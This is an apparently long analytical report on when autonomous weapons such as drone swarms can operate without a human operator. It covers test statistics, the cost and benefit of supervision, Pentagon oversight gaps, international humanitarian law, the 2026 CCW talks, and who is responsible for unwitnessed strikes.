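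The truck hunt shouldn't go ahead as planned. With the same density of civilian trucks as in the earlier example, the drones would meet six that they could attack by mistake. But the commander could limit each search to the two minutes after a radar detects a rocket launch. At 10 metres per second, the launcher can drive at most 1.2 km in that time, so the search area would be about 4.5 square km. On average, that area contains about 0.2 civilian trucks that the software would mistake for a target.

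This is a large improvement, but after ten such searches the drones would still have met about two. The commander could further restrict strikes to trucks that a drone's camera had followed continuously since the launch. The launch would then identify the truck, so the drone would not have to pick it out from similar vehicles. The plan would miss launchers that hid before a drone could see them, but the operator could approve strikes on those one at a time.

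### When the criteria conflict

The criteria often conflict. A strike on a launcher that is about to fire on a town is urgent, but it is also dangerous if the launcher is beside a school. A drone that keeps transmitting so that its operator can recall it may reveal its position to the enemy. Smaller warheads do less harm if they hit the wrong truck, but it may take several to destroy the right one. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, but when crewed forces are lost, people die and there is more pressure to retaliate.

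Neither the 2023 Directive nor the SIPRI and ICRC study by Boulanin and colleagues assigns weights to the criteria. The Directive largely leaves commanders, reviewers and lawyers to balance them, while the study offers a model, to be applied case by case, of how the weapon, the setting and the people interact. This flexibility is reasonable, since defending against missiles and hunting for trucks have little in common, but it also makes it easy for a commander under pressure to decide first and find supporting criteria afterwards.

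Adding up a mission's scores on each criterion would make the reasoning visible but could produce terrible decisions. A mission might score well on seven criteria and badly only on civilians, because a ferry full of passengers was crossing the area. Its short time limit and narrow area could then outweigh the risk to the passengers.

It would be better to treat some criteria as conditions that every unsupervised attack must meet. The commander would need good reason to think that the weapon can recognise its targets in the attack area, that few civilians are likely to be there, and that the weapon will stop before this changes. Urgency would count only if the plan met those conditions. If it didn't, the commander could narrow the plan, keep an operator in the loop, or not attack.

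## How reliable must the system be before supervision is reduced?

A weapon is reliable enough to go unsupervised when supervision would cause more harm, by blocking good strikes and causing delay, than it would prevent by stopping bad ones. That threshold varies by mission, and no public American rule sets a numerical value for it. Tests can show that a weapon has reached the threshold only if they are numerous and resemble the mission.

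### The American standard

The Department of Defense's 2023 Directive sets no numerical threshold for either of its main standards, "sufficient confidence" from testing and "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements (strikes on the wrong target). It says only that "acceptable" doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

The Directive covers both anti-missile guns and attack drones, so a single reliability figure would make little sense, but someone has to choose a figure for each weapon. Under the Directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expected to help settle how safe a weapon must be. No such thresholds appear to be public.

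The Directive is much more specific about the kinds of testing it wants.

| When | What the 2023 Directive requires |
|---|---|
| Before fielding | Checks of hardware and software, cyberattack tests, and realistic trials that include a search for unplanned behaviour. For AI, also evidence that it is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data |
| After a change | Tests that critical safety features still work and a search for new operating states. The director of operational testing can order extra trials of each new state |
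| In service | Data collection, and monitoring for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing |

Quick reprogramming lets engineers correct a fault within days, but every correction produces a weapon slightly different from the one the testers examined.

The Department of Defense has since issued more detailed guidance on testing. Its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the tests that engineers run while building a system. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) added a similar guidebook for autonomous systems.

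### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers put a weapon through 300 engagements and it never attacks the wrong target. Its error rate could still be 1%. A weapon with that rate has a 99% chance of passing any one trial, so its chance of passing all 300 is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

About one such weapon in 20 would finish with a perfect record. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound, because any weapon with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. For n independent trials without a failure, a handy approximation is:

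95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

(The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p. When p is small, the answer is close to 2.996 ÷ n.)

If a system completes 300 trials without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. In a war with 2,000 strikes, a 1% error rate would mean 20 wrong strikes. The true rate may be far lower, but showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, or two wrong strikes in 2,000, would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

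One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. If engineers then fix the fault, the weapon is probably better, but strictly speaking the count of trials starts again, because the 300 trials tested the old software.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that a military AI system might qualify as aligned, meaning that it does what its commanders intend, if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. This is a reasonable requirement, but its strictness depends entirely on how much testing counts as extensive. A system that completes thirty tests without a violation could still have a violation rate of almost 10%.

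The share of a weapon's engagements that are wrong also depends on what it encounters. Air-defence software might recognise every missile but mistake one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. During a heavy attack, with 100 missiles and 100 friendly flights in the air, it would almost never fire at a friendly aircraft. With the nine missiles and 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 Iraq campaign, the same software would make about four wrong engagements and nine right ones, an error rate of nearly a third. Testers can't discover this on a range that mostly presents real missiles, however many trials they run, because they also need to measure how often the weapon correctly ignores objects that aren't targets.

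### New places, decoys and shared faults

The 3/n estimate assumes that the trials fairly represent the conditions of the war. If 270 of the 300 trials took place in desert and 30 in farmland, the bound for farmland is nearly 10%, because only 30 trials count toward it. If none took place in a town, the trials give no bound for towns.

An enemy makes the test sample even less representative of combat. Suppose one scene in 1,000 fools the software. A test of 300 random scenes would have only about a one in four chance of including such a scene. But an enemy who discovered what made the scene confusing could recreate it wherever the weapon was likely to search, and the error rate there might approach 100%. The Directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", and testers should try to deceive the weapon, but they can only use tricks they have thought of.

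Shared faults are the most serious problem for swarms. Suppose 100 identical drones each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target on a mission. If their errors are independent, they will make an average of one wrong strike per mission, and ten or more would be extremely rare. If the errors all come from one flaw triggered by a certain light or road surface, all 100 drones will attack the wrong target in about one mission in 100 and make no errors in the rest. The average is the same in both cases, so evaluators can't tell them apart from the average alone.

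Shared faults also reduce the number of independent trials in a test record. Three missions with 100 drones produce 300 strikes, but only three trials of anything that affects the whole swarm. A flaw that appeared on 63% of missions would have about a 5% chance of appearing in none of the three. To test for such flaws, testers should spread the same number of flights over as many different days and places as possible.

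*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) finds related problems in software that pursues a goal through many steps. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that repeated trials are independent and that a result stays valid until someone changes the system. In a multi-step task, an early deviation can affect every later step. If errors are correlated, testers may think their estimate is more precise than it is.

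Evidence that a system is reliable can become outdated. One example is a system that tracks ships across several watches and gives the next officer its own inferences mixed in with its observations. The information it has stored affects its behavior, but nothing prompts a new test because the software version hasn't changed.

The review covers command software. A program that assigns targets to a swarm might have this problem, but a simple homing munition that keeps no memory between missions wouldn't. Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims and giving the evidence an expiry date. For a weapon, that could mean certifying it as reliable only against a certain class of vehicle in open desert, and only until its software changes or a year has passed.

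### When a supervisor is worth having

Whether to keep the operator depends on whether the machine performs better with a supervisor than alone. Even a good estimate of the machine's error rate isn't enough to decide this, because the operator may not improve performance.

Let e be the share of the machine's chosen strikes that are wrong, and H the average harm each one does. Without a supervisor, the average harm per chosen strike is e·H. A supervisor stops a share c of the wrong strikes, but also blocks a share b of the valid ones, each at a loss of L. Checking adds an average cost of delay, D. With a supervisor, the average harm is therefore:

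e·(1 − c)·H + (1 − e)·b·L + D

Supervision pays when this is less than e·H, which simplifies to:

e·c·H > (1 − e)·b·L + D

The values e = 2%, c = 50%, b = 5%, H = 100 and L = 5 are invented to illustrate the method. With them, the supervisor prevents an average harm of 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 per strike, but causes an average harm of 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.245 by blocking correct strikes. Supervision therefore reduces total harm as long as D stays below about 0.76. D would reach that level if waiting for the supervisor led to one disaster as bad as a wrong strike in about every 130 engagements.

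The formula can also be turned round to ask how reliable the machine has to be. Supervision stops paying when the machine's error rate falls below:

(b·L + D) ÷ (c·H + b·L)

With the other values unchanged, the required reliability depends on the cost of delay.

| Average cost of delay (D) | Supervision stops paying below this error rate | Clean, independent trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
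| 0 | 0.5% | About 600 |
| 0.25 | 1% | About 300 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | About 200 |
| 0.76 | 2% | About 150 |

If delay does no harm, supervision by this operator is worthwhile whenever the system's error rate is above 0.5%. A run of 300 trials without an error therefore doesn't justify removing the operator, because the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

In missile defence, L might be as high as H if blocking a valid shot means that a missile hits the ship. With L at 100, and if delay does no harm, the threshold rises to about 9%, so even a fairly unreliable machine would do better alone. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq were wrong even with crews at the controls, so a real weapon may not meet even this low standard when most nearby aircraft are friendly.

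### The values nobody knows

No public source gives all six values for a weapon in service. Tests can bound e only for the conditions they covered. D can change within minutes, for example when a second missile appears. H and L are partly moral judgements, since a planner must weigh a bystander's death against that of a soldier whom a blocked strike would have saved.

The least certain of the measurable values is c, the share of the system's wrong strikes that the operator catches. Experiments on how well people catch a machine's errors haven't tested trained crews through realistic shifts. To estimate c directly to within about ten percentage points, testers need around 100 attempted wrong strikes, which takes 5,000 engagements at an error rate of 2%. They could speed this up by planting mistakes in the trials, but an operator who sees a mistake every few minutes will be more alert than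 one who sees one a year, so the estimate of c would be too high.

The values also affect one another, since a more accurate machine may make its operator less attentive. If e falls from 2% to 1% and c falls from 50% to 25%, the harm the supervisor prevents drops from 1 to 0.25, almost exactly the harm that blocked strikes cause. The supervisor then provides almost no net benefit, partly because the machine has improved and partly because the supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. An operator who catches half of all isolated errors may catch hardly any when a shared fault sends a hundred drones the wrong way together.

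Average harm can also mislead. Suppose that of every 100 wrong strikes, 90 destroy an empty truck, with a harm of 20 each, and ten hit a full bus, with a harm of 820 each. The average is still 100. An operator who stops all ten bus strikes and 40 of the truck strikes catches 50% of the mistakes but prevents 90% of the harm. If the operator instead stops 50 truck strikes and no bus strikes, c is still 50%, but only 10% of the harm is prevented, which is less than the harm the operator does by blocking valid strikes. A trial should therefore record which mistakes the operator caught as well as how many.

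The calculation is more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for making a commander's decision, because it has so many unknowns. If one person wants to keep the operator and the other doesn't, they may be assuming different error rates or putting different values on bystanders' lives. More trials could settle only the disagreement about error rates.

An armed force could collect some of the missing evidence before it removes any operators. While operators still approve every strike, the software could record which targets it would have attacked by itself, and analysts could later compare those choices with what was there. This would test the software in real surroundings at little extra risk, though analysts may never learn what some targets were. The operators' decisions would also help show how often they block valid strikes and stop wrong ones.

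### Can simulation supply the trials?

Simulation is the obvious way to run thousands of trials cheaply, and the Directive encourages it for checking software changes. DARPA (2024) is trying to extend it to ethics through seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. It is not building weapons or their software. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the results are meant for weapons testers, who currently lack a common language for such questions.

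Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a two-phase, 24-month programme and compares its intended measure to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale of technological maturity. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said when DARPA announced the contracts.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded study, shows what such a measure might look like. It tested a simulated drone that searched an area for targets such as a mobile radar and marked them. The study broke five ethical principles down into 135 things a computer could measure, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle, and generated 215 versions of the mission with different approaches, hiding places and numbers of civilians. Several of the researchers work for Kitware,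 one of the seven ASIMOV contractors, though the paper doesn't name the programme.

Each measurement gets a difficulty score based on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The easiest condition sets the score, so a test in thick fog but no rain gets a low score. This cautious rule stops a single hard condition from making a test seem harder than it was. A separate confidence figure shows how often the drone passed.

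The drone recognised vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission, so it would have scored highly on a test that recorded only whether it found its targets. But it often marked targets that were close to bystanders, even in the easier versions of the mission. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

Anyone who reads only the difficulty score could choose the worse drone, because a failed measurement lowers the confidence figure but drops out of the score. In the paper's worked example, a drone that passes every measurement scores 30, while one that fails the easiest scores 50 with lower confidence. Combining many measurements could also hide an important failure. If all 135 measurements counted equally, a drone that always failed one and passed the rest would still have a confidence figure of about 99%.

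*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes testing a weapon on many situations drawn from two kinds of scenario, one where protecting its own side is more important and one where it should be less likely to fire. Using both is useful because a weapon could pass the second kind simply by never firing.

Thousands of simulated runs are weaker evidence than thousands of real ones. If the simulator renders smoke unrealistically, every run with smoke has the same flaw, and more runs won't expose it. Diller and colleagues also note that simulation can't measure the reliability of a physical kill switch or the hardware's resistance to tampering. CNAS (2025) warns more generally that technical measures of a system may not directly reflect its performance in operations. To make testing more efficient, it also recommends that test safety rules account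 for the different risk to human life when a vehicle has nobody aboard. That could allow more live trials, which would help show whether the simulator is accurate.

### Who checks the evidence

All this testing needs qualified people, and the Pentagon's AI oversight is short of them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit agency, examines how the department carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The 2023 Directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that approach. It also requires the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who leads the Responsible AI effort, to issue guidance on testing such AI.

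GAO found that this office faces "collaboration and workforce challenges". According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the report at length, the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, and a council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said collaboration would have eased problems they had during that gap. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

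GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, such as automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether there would be any. Six had identified operational risks. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.

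These answers are a warning sign, but they don't show that any particular weapon is unreliable. GAO chose ten of at least 378 projects, so the proportions may not hold for the rest, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are still troubling, because a force that doesn't monitor its weapons in service won't notice when its test results are out of date.

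The Pentagon also lacks a good measure of its own progress. By April 2026 it had finished 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, or about 55%. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the Pentagon's target for the end of fiscal 2025 had been 76%, and it had no metrics for whether the completed tasks were making AI more trustworthy. An Air Force respondent also said that companies' proprietary models reveal too little about their data and algorithms. That would make it hard for testers to tell whether two different drones share the same hidden fault.

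Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", NPR reports. He was talking about committees and development schedules rather than operators, but reducing supervision involves the same kind of comparison, between the harm from delay and the harm from errors that more checking would have caught. His argument is easy to accept for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but for a drone that can circle while someone looks again, he would need to show what harm the delay does.

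## What does international law require when nobody is watching?

No general rule of international law requires an operator to watch every attack. The law of war does require the people who plan and launch an attack to choose lawful targets, limit the harm to civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. The last duty is the hardest to meet without an operator. Good test results don't guarantee that an unlawful attack will be called off, because a drone that recognises a model of truck perfectly may still strike one that stopped carrying soldiers an hour ago.

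### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye never joined it, but the ICRC holds that these rules also bind every state as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change over time, as the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains. A warship is a military objective by nature and nearly always remains one, but a hotel is a military objective only while it serves the enemy's forces, for example by housing troops.

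People can gain protection from attack within seconds, by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it. Even the white flag has no agreed meaning. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. Because the rule concerns what the attacker could expect, a strike can kill civilians and still be lawful. When a weapon will strike several times, the attacker has to decide which strikes to weigh together. If drones attack the radars of a single air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that each strike's value includes its contribution to disabling the whole system.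 If the drones hunt for unconnected rocket launchers, the commander has to justify each strike separately, and can't offset civilian deaths beside a school with nineteen strikes on empty roads that harmed no civilians.

Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and give a warning if circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible, considering both military and humanitarian needs. A commander does not have to use a surveillance drone that the force doesn't have, but would need a good reason not to use an available one.

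These legal duties fall on people. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* agrees, and concludes that a weapon doesn't have to make legal determinations itself. The ICRC concludes that the commander must make them all beforehand, by assessing every possible strike across the whole area and period of the weapon's use and allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

Hardly any weapon could meet the "every possible strike" standard if it were taken literally, since shells miss and homing missiles sometimes lock on to the wrong ship. The words "reasonably foreseeable" make the standard workable. In the two-hour hunt near a town, the planner expected the drones to meet six civilian trucks that the software would mistake for targets. The ICRC would call that launch an indiscriminate attack, which seems right.

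The paper's argument about swarms is weaker. It argues that if a swarm's machine-learned behaviour can be predicted only as a set of probabilities, the swarm is probably indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful everywhere. But artillery shells also land in a statistical pattern. Whether a weapon is indiscriminate depends on how wide the pattern is and how well the testers know it.

### To whom does it become apparent?

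Under Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The article doesn't specify who must do this, although the preceding paragraph applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The drafters were probably thinking of a pilot or an artillery observer, but a drone that is out of contact has neither.

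On the narrowest reading, the duty begins only when a person learns that something is wrong. If nobody is watching, nothing becomes apparent to anyone, so nobody breaks the rule. The wording allows this reading, and practice gives it some support, since nobody can recall an artillery shell and lawyers don't regard shells as unlawful for that reason. But this reading would give commanders a reason not to look, because one who switched off a working camera would have fewer duties than one who left it on.

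The ICRC reads the article as imposing a duty to cancel that continues after launch, so instructions given in advance aren't enough by themselves. A weapon should be designed so that its user can monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. But even the ICRC doesn't call for live supervision of every weapon. It accepts weapons that don't allow such monitoring and deactivation, provided they can destroy or neutralise themselves and have a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their purpose.

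International law has previously limited how long a weapon may remain dangerous without supervision. A 1907 convention banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control.

A drone's software might break off an attack when the camera detects a bus beside the target. If such a function exists and works, a commander may well have to use it as a feasible precaution. But detecting a bus doesn't establish that the harm would be excessive, which depends on who is aboard and how much the target matters. The ICRC insists that a person must make that judgement. A defender of the software can reply that the commander already made it by ordering the drone to abort near any bus, but this reply holds only for dangers the commander foresaw.

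The case is harder when a drone transmits clear pictures of the bus to a headquarters where nobody has opened the feed. A strict court might judge the force by everything its sensors had sent it, while a lenient one might consider only what somebody had seen. No court seems to have decided the point.

How long the duty to cancel an attack lasts depends on when the attack begins. In the ICRC's view, each strike is an attack that starts when someone activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. If a drone searched for two hours, the duty would then last two hours. If the attack began only when the drone selected a truck, the duty might last 20 seconds, and few operators could do anything useful in that time. The ICRC's view also fits the rules on landmines, several of which apply as soon as someone lays the mine.

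The most convincing reading connects the duty to cancel with the duty to take feasible precautions. The customary version of Article 57(2)(b), as the ICRC states it, requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack. If live supervision is practical and would probably spare civilians, a commander needs a good reason to remove it. The weapon's speed doesn't justify removing it if a slower weapon would have worked. But if nobody could supervise usefully, as with a ship's gun firing at missiles, the commander may rely on limits set beforehand. If jamming cuts the link, the commander isn't at fault for failing to cancel the attack, but may be at fault for launching a drone that was sure to continue without the link.

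### The limits the ICRC wants

Because states read the existing rules differently, the ICRC wants a new treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, and only in places without civilians or civilian objects. The treaty would also limit how long these weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many strikes they make. Users would have to supervise them effectively and be able to step in and deactivate them in time.

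The ICRC says these limits follow current practice, in which militaries mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, almost always with an operator who can intervene. A destroyer's automatic defence system could probably comply with the limits far out at sea.

The drawback of requiring that no civilians be present is clearer on land. A truck-mounted rocket launcher is a military objective by nature, but if it stands beside a town, the requirement would rule out an autonomous weapon even when the launcher is about to fire on that town. The ICRC could reply that an operator may still select the launcher and attack it with an ordinary weapon. That works if there is time and a working communications link.

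### What states mean by human control

Many governments want a treaty to guarantee "meaningful human control". In September 2025, 42 states called for negotiations on the draft that a UN expert group was preparing, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for such a treaty. Peys (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts 39 of them as parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the group met. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

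They were ready to negotiate, but they hadn't settled what control means. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had already asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier and less directly.

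The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", clearly allows the second, whereas "control" suggests some power over what happens after launch. Türkiye takes a similar position. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, Türkiye said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Russia accepts the word "control" but wants each state to decide what it involves. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is important to compliance with the law, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. China told the same meeting that it supports further developing rules under the convention by consensus.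 That is more open than Russia's position, but China has defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a rule based on its definition might restrict very little.

### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is not a treaty; it contains a "set of elements" for a possible instrument and leaves open whether that instrument should be binding.

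The elements define an autonomous weapon by what it can do. In den Bosch stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description of such a weapon, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A drone that can pick its own targets, but waits for approval because of a standing order, might therefore be autonomous under the elements but only semi-autonomous under US policy, where the owners' intention counts.

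The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category of targets from which the weapon chooses doesn't count. This closely matches the American distinction between a marked column of tanks and any tank of the same model.

In den Bosch described a requirement to exercise control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, along with measures for doing so. The July draft had included four such measures and a ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Türkiye recorded its understanding that one of the measures permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. If other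 states read it the same way, approval before launch could be enough.

Important limits were dropped to reach consensus. Earlier drafts had restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, but the ICRC found that limit missing from the July draft, which also had no ban on targeting people. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, shows the chair removing a paragraph that called on states to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

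### The review conference and the General Assembly

The convention's review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with this text. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a majority couldn't impose one.

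The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. States agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to American as well as Russian opposition. An AFP report, The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), presents the result more hopefully, as opening a route to an agreement. Talks will continue, but the conference did not change the law that applies when a commander decides whether to remove an operator.

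Votes in the UN General Assembly show how many states want more, though its resolutions don't bind them.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and every member state has a seat. Russia and India voted against the 2023 resolution and China abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The 2024 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from the record of the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The 2025 resolution asked the convention's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to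 future negotiations". The parties completed them, but the negotiations most of them wanted have not begun.

### What Trump and Xi left unwritten

After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

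The two accounts are compatible, but an officer could not use either to decide whether to keep an operator at the console. Both would allow the operator to leave, because a person who approves a two-hour search before launch is "involved" in the decision. Nobody published a definition of military decisions, a list of the weapons covered, or a way to check compliance. By contrast, the White House's written account of Xi's November 2024 meeting with President Biden specifically affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

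### Who answers for a strike nobody saw?

Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to hunt for military trucks. One drone, while out of contact, hits a minibus and kills eight civilians, and nobody on the commander's side sees it.

The commander's state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and soldiers launched the drones, so the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. But it owes compensation under the Protocol only if someone broke a rule, and a reasonable mistake may not break any. States sometimes pay anyway, as the United States did in 1996, when it agreed to give $61.8 million to the families of those killed in the USS Vincennes's shooting down of the Iranian airliner, without accepting legal liability.

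Convicting the commander of a crime is much harder. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to them. A commander who knew that the software mistook minibuses for trucks, and launched an attack on market day, might be guilty of the second crime. A commander who relied in good faith on misleading test results probably wouldn't be. The Protocol's standard, "wilfully", is wider. In the Galić case of 2003, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it includes recklessness but not carelessness.

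In law, "command responsibility" applies only to superiors who knew, or had reason to know, that their subordinates were committing crimes and who failed to prevent or punish them. It would cover a commander who knew that an operator kept launching drones into villages without checking for civilians. It doesn't cover a mistake made by the drone itself, because a drone can't commit a crime. In that case, a prosecutor has to examine the decision to launch.

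The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that no one can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't predict it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

One answer is that the commander is responsible for the risk. A commander who knows a weapon's error rate can't predict which strikes will be wrong, but has chosen to accept that some will be and can be made to justify that choice. An artillery officer who fires at targets beyond the horizon is in a similar position. If the risk was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame, as with many accidents in war that don't involve software.

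This answer is less satisfying when responsibility is divided among engineers, testers, reviewers and the commander. Each decision can look defensible even if the result is a weapon that nobody should have used. It would help to name in advance one officer who must confirm that the evidence fits the mission, provided that officer can refuse.

Campaigners think supervision is essential to responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the draft's recognition that responsibility can't pass to machines, but argues that this recognition means little without meaningful human control. A delegate in another United Nations transcript argued that courts need human control to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. Courts don't need someone to watch each strike for that, because a captain who orders half an hour of automatic fire is easy to identify. But the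 commander must understand what the weapon is likely to do, because punishing someone for a result nobody could have foreseen only makes them a scapegoat.

When nobody witnesses a strike, the main problem is the loss of evidence. The drone may have destroyed itself and its recordings along with the minibus, so investigators may never learn what the software detected, or even which side fired. Forces can reduce this problem by having drones transmit their final images and the reason for selecting each target whenever a link exists, and by sending another drone to look afterwards. Live supervision also helps, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone answers for a mistake. The Pentagon cleared the crew of the Vincennes, for example, even though the ship's control room was full of witnesses.

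### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

Some opponents would object to unsupervised weapons even if they never hit the wrong person. Alongside its legal concerns, the ICRC (2021) raised ethical concerns about losing human judgement in the use of force, and the ICRC (2026) describes the dilemma as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". In the strongest version of this argument, people killed by software for matching a profile are wronged because nobody considered them as human beings who might be spared. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines shouldn't have the power of life and death over people.

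Defenders answer that people killed in war have rarely received this kind of consideration. A gunner shelling a trench knows nothing about the people in it, and the F-16 pilot who bombed a compound through cloud never saw it. These examples show that dying unseen isn't new, but not that it is acceptable. People also chose to attack that trench and that compound, whereas nobody chose the particular soldier a searching drone happened to find.

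Another answer is that living people also have dignity. If software made fewer mistakes than frightened young soldiers, more civilians would die when a human had to make the decision, and it would be hard to explain to their families why the manner of killing mattered more than those lives. This is a strong reply if software does make fewer mistakes, but so far nobody has published evidence that it does in weapons that search for people, who can surrender in ways that sensors easily misread.

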